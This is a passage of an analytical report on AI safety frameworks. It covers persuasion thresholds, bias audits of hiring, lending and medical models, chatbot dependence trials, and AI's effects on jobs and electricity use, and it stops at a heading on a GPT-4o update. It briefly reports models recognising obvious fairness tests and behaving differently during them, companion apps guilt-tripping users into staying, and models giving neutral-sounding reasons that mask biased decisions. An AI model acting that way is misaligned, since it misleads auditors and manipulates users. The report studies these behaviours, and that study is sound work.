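The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is hard to apply to persuasion. Most changes of opinion fade within months, which suggests that persuasion doesn't meet it. But a change timed to an election could have a lasting result, because voters who change their minds back a month later can't take back their votes.

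### The likely reason for each change

The best explanation for OpenAI's removal of persuasion in 2025 is the set of five criteria it introduced in the same document. OpenAI mentioned no experiment showing that models were less persuasive than it had feared when it explained the decision. The best evidence that the danger is small in ordinary use came 19 months later, so it can't have been the reason for the removal, though it makes the decision look more reasonable in hindsight.

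The new rule may also have been convenient for OpenAI, because GPT-4o may already have exceeded the company's description of Medium. The March 2025 version of the model, which already existed when OpenAI dropped the category, moved opinions by 11.8 points in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues. Randomly chosen people moved them by 4.7 points in the later contest. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different issues and control groups, but it gives Bogen's concern some basis. It doesn't show that OpenAI changed the rule to avoid a High rating.

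Google says it added the category because of new research, though this research mainly provided a way to test for manipulation, not proof that models had become more dangerous. Legal pressure probably contributed too, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published two months earlier, names harmful manipulation as a risk. But Google did much more than list the category, since it developed tests and ran them on thousands of people. Its more lenient rule about slow harms also mattered, because a company that strictly applied OpenAI's fifth criterion might have rejected the same threshold.

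OpenAI's 2026 decision to list manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework is the clearest case of legal pressure, since that framework is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of laws on frontier AI. If new evidence had changed OpenAI's mind, it could have restored persuasion to the Preparedness Framework, or at least set tiers for manipulation like those for the other risks. It has done neither and still prefers to deal with the problem after release.

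## What experiments show about discrimination and emotional dependence

A company can set a threshold for a harm only if it can test for that harm reliably. Discrimination is easier to test for than emotional dependence because researchers can have a model assess the same job applicant under two different names, but they can't observe the same person over the same month both with and without a chatbot.

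### How a matched-pair test works

In a matched-pair test, researchers show a model two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, so that one seems to come from a White person and the other from a Black person. If the decisions differ consistently, the name must be the cause. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that the test can't show why the model responded to the name. A name may suggest social class as well as race.

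Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models this way. They used 6,006 real American job postings with four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in all, and asked each model whether to call the applicant for a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, treated both applicants alike in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it called back only the applicant with the White-sounding name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-sounding name. The gap in callback rates is the difference between these two numbers, divided by the number of pairs:

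gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test, a standard check for paired data, shows whether chance could explain the gap. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with unequal outcomes should split about evenly, with roughly 698 each way. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Any result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap was also larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies.

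Newer models gave very different results.

| Model | Year | Gap in callback rates | Names favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.12 points | White-sounding |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.61 points | Black-sounding |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 3.01 points | Black-sounding |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 0.16 points | Neither (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 0.14 points | Neither (not significant) |

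Of the 13 models released since 2024, none significantly favoured White-sounding names and seven favoured Black-sounding names, even after a correction for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training methods first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. A threshold would therefore have to limit gaps in both directions, since losing an interview because of a White-sounding name is also discrimination.

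### Hiring, lending and medicine

Simple tests find little racial bias in recent models. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, credit applications and descriptions of emergency patients. The models rated each person, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked people in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White-sounding names and others was significant after correction. For job shortlists, the gap between Black- and White-sounding names was 0.2 points, and the data ruled out a gap much larger than half a point.

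However, when the four applications in a group were identical except for the names, the models described the task as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, without being prompted, and ranked all four applicants equally. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time, and they still showed no significant bias. But a company that relied on an obvious test could pass it without learning how its model behaves in real use.

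More realistic instructions can bring the bias back. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took models that showed almost no bias in simple tests, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even though the instructions also told the models not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so an employer who read it wouldn't have noticed the problem.

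Karvonen and Marks also reduced the gaps by finding the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to race and gender, and adjusting them to a neutral midpoint while the model was running. The gaps usually fell below one point and always below 2.5. With a closed model, only the developer can make this adjustment. A framework could therefore require a safeguard when a model exceeds the limit, as frameworks do for biological knowledge.

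A company that tested only callbacks might conclude that its model favoured women, and overlook lower pay offers. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested were more likely to call back women than men. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

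The candidates' names, titles and pronouns explain only part of the salary gap. Where they had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Keita and colleagues also described the male candidates with words such as "decisive" and the female ones with words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way.

The largest gaps appeared in a study that used no names. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real American mortgage applications and changed only the neighbourhood details. One version gave figures for an area where many residents belonged to an ethnic minority, and the other gave figures for a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region with a similar average income. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of applications from mainly Hispanic areas of New York, but only 34.0% of the same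 applications when they seemed to come from White areas. Two of the other three models also rejected applications from minority areas significantly more often, though the gaps were smaller.

Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably help, and sometimes widened the gap. When a model rejected both versions, it tended to give more reasons for rejecting the one from the minority area. This could leave the applicant with more to fix before applying again.

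All four models in the mortgage study were small and fairly old, so the results don't show that a leading model would do the same. A single test can also be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B had the strongest preference for Black-sounding names in the hiring study but was harder on applicants from mainly Black areas in the mortgage study, so it makes little sense to call it biased for or against Black people in general.

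Changing the marker of a user's race can reverse the result, even within a single task. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements of race. When GPT-5.2 answered identical legal questions, some of these markers led to more favourable advice for Black users and others to less favourable advice.

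Medical studies also disagree. Doctors have a record of undertreating pain in patients from ethnic minorities, so *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was significant after correction, and the models rated pain practically the same for every group. The results for opioid prescriptions were less precise. A smaller first study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so the researchers say they detected no difference but haven't proved there is none.

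The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. Depending on the model and its settings, a White male patient received the higher dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A hospital that checked only for racial bias could approve a model that treated all groups equally but poorly.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues that did find large differences. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different descriptions of the patient's social background. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients than for others with the same symptoms. The study stated the patient's identity outright and covered sexuality and homelessness as well as race. A company that tested only race and sex, the most common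 choices, would miss such a difference.

### OpenAI's study of users' names

A chatbot might also discriminate against the person using it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this by having six models answer real ChatGPT requests as if they came from users with different names. GPT-4o compared the answers and judged whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. Since answers also vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the cases in which the stereotype was reversed.

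OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) covered millions of conversations and 66 common tasks. It found no significant difference in the quality of answers, and harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, with a rate above 2% when it wrote stories. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o's judgements about gender more than 90% of the time but less often about race, so the figures for racial stereotypes are less reliable.

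OpenAI wrote in 2024 that this method would "inform deployment decision making for future systems", and was still using a version of it in 2026. The system card for GPT-5.6 describes a test using more than 600 prompts that produced especially high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI compares the answers given to users with typically male and typically female names, then divides the score by ten to estimate the rate of bias in ordinary use. This estimate may be wrong for a newer model, whose worst biases might appear on other prompts.

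OpenAI therefore already has a routine test that produces a single number, and it could set a threshold for that number. The threshold would protect ChatGPT's users from stereotyped answers but do little for job applicants, because a chatbot that gives Mary good career advice might still reject her application when an employer uses it to sort candidates.

### Why a good benchmark score may not predict fair decisions

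Developers often measure bias with question-answering benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known correct answers. BBQ is one of the best known. Many of its questions test whether the model will fill a gap in a story with a stereotype. For example, a story might mention a man and a woman who work at a hospital, without giving their jobs, followed by the question "Which of them is the nurse?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

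Leading models now give that answer almost every time. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. BBQ and one similar test found almost no bias, but the other eight all found some bias about gender and occupations.

An employer's software usually has to choose someone, so it can't answer "unknown". When Guey and colleagues made the models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models mostly favoured women over men. In a further test on social class, they picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. But when the models wrote freely, they tended to repeat traditional stereotypes about men and women. A model can therefore learn to avoid bias on an obvious test and still be biased in its decisions or writing.

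*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It compares how neutrally models answer BBQ questions with how neutrally they continue a similar story. Models that did better on the questions didn't write more neutral stories, in either English or Korean.

The tests also ranked the models differently from most to least biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and got 0.07, while random rankings would average 0.12. They had only eight usable tests and nine models that had completed all of them, so they could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. The lack of strong agreement is a serious problem for a customer who wants to buy the fairest model, but it matters less for a threshold, which only requires a company to decide whether one model exceeds a fixed limit on one test.

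The company would have to choose that test in advance. Otherwise, it could run ten tests and report only the one its model passed. It would also have to allow for measurement error. With a limit of one percentage point on callback gaps, GPT-3.5-turbo would clearly fail, because its true gap was probably between 1.82 and 2.43 points. With a limit of two points, the result would be uncertain even after 24,024 pairs.

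The evidence supports setting thresholds for particular uses, such as sorting job applications, and testing models against them with realistic instructions and several kinds of demographic marker. It doesn't support a single bias score for a whole model. OpenAI likewise relies on several sets of tests to assess biological weapons risk.

### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

Emotional dependence is harder to measure because it develops in a person over time, so researchers have to follow real users.

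*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice) and subject (personal, impersonal, or anything they liked).

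Participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that harms other parts of life). For dependence, they reported how much they felt they needed the chatbot and whether being without it distressed them.

On average, people became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so something other than chatbot use, such as holidays or the time of year, could have caused these changes.

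People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than people who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. They also reported more problematic use. These links were statistically strong, but they don't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to talk. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT for company, and adjusting for loneliness at the start of the month wouldn't account for that. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign people different amounts of time with ChatGPT.

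Random assignment did show that a chatbot's design affects how much people use it. Participants assigned to the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those assigned to text. Among people who spent the same amount of time, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, although this advantage shrank with heavier use. But this comparison doesn't show the full effect of giving someone a voice chatbot, because it leaves out the extra time that the voices encouraged.

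People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and practical advice. If so, a company couldn't prevent dependence just by steering its chatbot away from talk of feelings.

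The trial may also have missed some early changes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion report, notes that the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of conversations. By then the average score for dependence was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trial didn't vary how readily ChatGPT agreed with or praised people, so it can't show whether flattery makes users more dependent.

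### Companion chatbots and possible benefits

A randomised trial found that an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, although chatbots that companies design to act as friends or partners might be expected to do more harm than ChatGPT. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with the companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

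This is a better comparison than the ChatGPT trial's, because one group had no chatbot. But 183 people are too few to detect a small effect, and people who agree to use a companion for a study may differ from those who seek one out. A company might also design its product to keep people talking. The same source describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to say goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty. These tactics significantly increased how long people kept using the app.

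Studies of people who chose to use companion chatbots are less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports repeated surveys of people who use Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and the researchers link this decline to less contact with other people. They didn't assign anyone to use the service, so people who were already withdrawing from their friends may have been more likely to keep using it.

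Other studies find benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites work by Garofalo and Vecchione and by Martin and colleagues in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. A threshold that stopped people from talking to chatbots about their feelings could therefore harm some of the people it is meant to protect.

*CoMPASS* offers a more precise target. In this test, a simulated user grows increasingly attached to a chatbot, until they have cut themselves off from other people and depend on it almost completely. The test measures whether the chatbot encourages this. A chatbot that encourages this dependence is failing its user, whether or not chatbots are good for most people.

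OpenAI has a related test for users under 18 and reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests are quick enough to run before every release, so a company could set a limit on how often its chatbot encourages dependence. But no trial has yet shown that a better score leads to fewer dependent users. OpenAI's biological tests have a similar weakness, since a model's answers about laboratory work don't prove that a novice could use them to make a weapon.

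### OpenAI's criteria and rare severe cases

These experiments are most relevant to whether the harms are measurable, the second of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a danger. Discrimination meets this criterion for specific decisions such as hiring. Emotional dependence meets it only partly, because developers can measure a chatbot's behavior more easily than its effects on people. The experiments also provide evidence of a plausible path to harm, though this evidence is much stronger for discrimination, where changing one detail changes the decision.

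Comparing models with human recruiters helps in applying the "net new" criterion. GPT-3.5-turbo's bias was only slightly larger than the recruiters', and most newer models don't share it. None of the experiments tested whether AI spreads bias further because thousands of employers rely on the same model.

The experiments offer little evidence that discrimination is severe by OpenAI's definition. If a model with GPT-3.5-turbo's bias screened ten million applications from Black candidates, about 212,000 fewer would lead to a callback than if the candidates had White-sounding names. That would be a serious injustice, but the economic loss would depend on how many of those callbacks would have led to jobs. On the last criterion, bias in a model seems fixable, since Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced it. The chatbot trials were too short to show whether people recover from dependence.

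Short trials are also a poor way to find rare but severe harm. Suppose a chatbot caused death or grave injury to one user in 100,000. Among 500 million users, that would be 5,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Yet a trial of 981 people would have about a 1% chance of including at least one of them. Researchers would need roughly 300,000 participants for a 95% chance, and a comparison group of similar size to judge whether the chatbot was responsible.

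The people most at risk are the least likely to take part in experiments. No participant in the ChatGPT trial averaged more than 28 minutes a day, and most had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about a teenager who talks to one for hours every night. Researchers can't ethically assign a vulnerable person to do that. Evidence about such cases has to come from sources such as companies' usage records and lawsuits, where it is much harder to separate harm the chatbot caused from problems the person already had.

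## What data on jobs and electricity show

The evidence on job loss and environmental damage comes from payrolls, layoff announcements and electricity statistics, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on a whole economy. These records show the size of a change well but are much worse at showing how much of it AI caused, and they rarely identify which company's model was involved.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

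The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could take over or speed up. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while cleaning and manual labour are not.

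They found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have reached 1.10 times their starting level, but they stood at 0.89:

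shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

The shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs left or lost them less often than before. Their employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them do the task themselves. This is some of the better evidence that AI plays a part, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office work would produce that difference.

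### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back at about the same time. Either could have reduced hiring even if AI had no effect. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet raise the interest-rate explanation in *Looking for the Ladder*, a critique from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

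To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between the occupations. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Employment growth in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
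| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points (weak statistical evidence) |
| All three | −8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The three economists had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply to critics, that rates poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. But their measure of sensitivity to rates uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some effects of the 2022 rate increases on office work.

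To account for over-hiring, they left out technology firms and, separately, all computer occupations. The gap barely changed in either case, so the correction in technology hiring can't fully explain it. However, exposed occupations of all kinds did well during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed group had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018–19. It has since fallen by 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

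Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. Most exposed jobs employ graduates, and adjusting for education halves the gap. If school closures left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them anyway, and in that case the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range and describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

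The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller figure could not be distinguished from chance. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services and differed most for education, health and public administration. ADP's firms are larger than average, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small firms outside the sample.

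Government employment records support the general pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The paper also compares industries within each state and estimates that unexpected changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through the middle of 2025. That is a larger role than the ADP study gives them, but it leaves most of the decline unexplained.

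Another Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), tracks people by field of study. Among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, employment initially fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, writes that new research on college majors strengthens the case for AI's role but doesn't rule out the correction in technology hiring as an explanation.

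In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers' interests, instead blames much of young graduates' difficulty on a low rate of hiring across the economy, and finds no large losses from AI in high-tech sectors. A hiring slump hurts newcomers most because they have no job to keep. It could hurt newcomers to exposed occupations more than other newcomers, since many of them start work later, after university. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, which is hard to explain this way.

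### Layoffs and missing jobs

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or discharge in a typical month.

This method relies on employers to separate AI from other causes, so the resulting count can be too low or too high. A company that stops hiring or lets a team shrink as people leave never announces a layoff, so the count misses the effect that the payroll studies found. A company with falling sales, however, may prefer to tell investors that it is replacing staff with AI. Lichtenberg also gives monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May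 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI models didn't become less capable between those months, so the difference probably reflects a few large announcements and changes in what employers chose to say.

In June, Goldman also estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. Since 2022, construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 more than the wider trend in construction. These jobs offset some of the losses in national statistics, but few claims handlers who lose their jobs will retrain as electricians, and the construction jobs end when the building is finished.

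*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a much larger figure, from a November 2026 report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so much of the gap consists of jobs that employers never created.

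Extending a trend doesn't isolate AI's effect, because the gap would include every influence on white-collar hiring since 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. They also have some more specific evidence. The share of job postings for beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged in the economy as a whole. But that average includes the boom years, when employers in those industries were unusually keen to hire.

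Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution concluded in 2025 that AI's effect on the overall job market was nearly indiscernible, Money reported. This is consistent with the payroll research. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a serious problem for them can have little effect on a national total.

OpenAI's definition of severe economic damage starts at about $200 billion. Assuming a salary of $60,000, the 208,000 people in Goldman's count would lose about $12.5 billion if they were all out of work for a year. If AI had caused the entire gap of 1.5 million jobs, the lost pay at the same salary would be $90 billion a year. That is an upper limit, because AI almost certainly didn't cause the whole gap, but even losses at that rate would take more than two years to reach $200 billion. The losses so far are also far smaller than those Amodei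 warned of in 2025.

### Electricity use and emissions

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the agency projects that their use will reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and that AI facilities will account for about three quarters of the increase, or nearly 390 terawatt-hours.

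The 2025 total covers far more than AI, because data centres also stream films, store photographs and run banks' software. *Energy and AI*, a 2025 IEA report, estimates that generating electricity for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At $190 of damage per tonne, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 central estimate, the climate damage comes to about $34 billion a year, only part of which is due to AI.

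Developers usually describe their energy use per query, which makes it look tiny. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but gave no method. Google published a method that August and a figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps. Active AI chips used about 58% of this. The rest went to other processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and overheads such as cooling.

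A rough yearly total for ChatGPT follows from Altman's figure and the 2.5 billion prompts a day that OpenAI reported in July 2025:

0.34 watt-hours × 2.5 billion × 365 ≈ 310 billion watt-hours = 0.31 terawatt-hours

That is about as much as 30,000 American homes use, and less than a thousandth of what all data centres used in 2025. By this measure, ordinary chatbot conversations are a minor environmental problem.

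But the calculation omits most of what AI companies do with electricity, including training, serving business customers who reach the models through their own software, and everything other developers run. It also assumes that people still use chatbots as they did in mid-2025, whereas an AI agent can work on one request for hours. If 1% of those prompts started agent tasks that each used 500 times as much energy as an average query, the total would be six times as high. Better hardware and software would lower the total, though. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year.

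Google's figure would be a worse starting point for a yearly total, even though the company explains it better, because it is a median. Multiplying a median by the number of prompts undercounts the energy used by the few prompts that need a great deal of it.

A data centre that drew a gigawatt all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, about 28 times the total for ChatGPT's conversations. Companies are building sites of this size because they expect to train larger models and run many more agents, so their construction plans are a better guide to future demand than the electricity used per query.

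### Local effects on grids, water and bills

A harm that is small globally can be large for the people living near it. PJM runs the grid for 13 American states and Washington, DC, and pays power stations to guarantee they will be available. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of those guarantees for the year starting in June 2025. That is about $140 for each of the region's roughly 67 million people, though businesses pay part of it.

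New demand doesn't always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. The effect on bills therefore depends on whether an area has spare capacity and how regulators divide the cost of new power lines, and a developer couldn't learn either by testing a model.

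Estimates of water use vary widely with what a company counts. Google estimated that its median prompt uses 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, counting the water used for cooling at its data centres. The French developer Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a page-long answer, more than 170 times as much, but it counted the whole life cycle, including the water used to make the hardware. A framework that limited water use would need one definition for every company, or each could choose the one that gave it the lowest figure.

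Local harms are often easier to trace to a company than to AI. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. The link to AI is much clearer in Memphis, where xAI ran gas turbines to power the computers that train its Grok models. Residents complained about air pollution for months before the county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

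### One company's release and a whole industry's effects

A frontier safety framework governs what one company develops and releases, so it needs some connection between that company's decisions and the harm. For jobs, this connection is almost impossible to observe. ADP removes employers' names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell which firms had adopted AI or whose model they used. They compared states instead. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. States with heavy use also differ in many other ways, including how many technology firms they have.

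Even a perfect record of who used which model wouldn't show how many jobs a delay would save, because customers could switch to a competitor. Suppose OpenAI supplied 40% of the AI that insurers use to process claims, and held back a new model to protect jobs. If 90% of its customers bought a similar model elsewhere, the delay would prevent only 4% of the job losses (40% × 10%).

This is not a good reason to exclude job loss, because the same is often true of the dangers that companies do track. Anthropic writes in its policy that the overall level of catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. A terrorist whom Claude refuses to help can try another model, just as an insurer can.

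A company's dependence on its rivals is in one respect a bigger problem for weapons than for electricity. An attacker needs only one model without adequate safeguards, so a single careless developer can undo much of what the others achieve. But if one company cuts its electricity use by a terawatt-hour and its customers don't move elsewhere, the industry's total is a terawatt-hour lower than it would have been, whatever its competitors do. A company that tracks the risk from biological weapons, even though the outcome also depends on its rivals, can't reasonably exclude electricity or jobs for that reason.

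Anthropic responded to this dependence by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and by promising to do more when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It kept tracking the dangers. The same arrangement could work for job loss. A company could commit to testing which occupations' tasks its new models can do and publishing the results, whatever its competitors did. It could also recommend stronger measures that would make sense only if every developer adopted them.

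Energy use is easier to attribute than job loss because a company knows how much electricity it buys. It can sometimes attribute that use to a single model. Mistral estimated that training Mistral Large 2 and running it for 18 months caused emissions equivalent to 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Larger developers could publish similar figures for each major release, although they would need a rule for dividing a server's emissions among the models it runs.

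### How the two harms fare against OpenAI's criteria

AI could plausibly cause both harms. The causal path is nearly certain for electricity, because computers need power and much of it still comes from fossil fuels. For jobs, there is fairly good evidence that AI has reduced hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, but weak evidence that it has reduced employment overall.

Job loss may be more measurable than it seems. The exposure ratings in the payroll study came from researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, and the data on how people use Claude came from Anthropic. Both identified occupations where young people's employment later fell behind. They describe types of work rather than a particular model's ability, but a developer could test each new model on the same tasks before release. Electricity use is easy to measure with a meter, but not with the capability tests that OpenAI's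 wording requires.

Neither job loss nor climate damage has clearly reached OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The highest estimate of lost pay is $90 billion a year, and the climate damage from all data centres is about $34 billion. However, the criterion requires only a plausible route to severe harm, and job loss meets it if the companies' own leaders are even partly right in their predictions. Climate damage could reach the threshold only if OpenAI added it up over several years.

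Automation and data centres both existed in 2021, so whether their effects meet the "net new" criterion depends on scale. AI's expected share of new electricity demand by 2030 is large enough to make a reasonable case that its electricity use qualifies. The case for job losses is less settled, because the employment shortfall among young workers is new but researchers disagree about how much of it AI caused.

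The payroll data support the view that job loss does not meet the last criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable". The gap among young workers took more than three years to reach 19%, and economists were publishing updates while it grew. Regulators also have time to act on higher bills and water shortages. Carbon dioxide is the exception because it is so hard to remove from the atmosphere.

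## How companies handle excluded harms outside their frameworks

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all say that other teams and policies deal with risks outside their frameworks. OpenAI's handling of emotional dependence is the best case for checking this claim, because since spring 2025 the company has published an account of a serious mistake, the tests it added afterwards and many of their scores.

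### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

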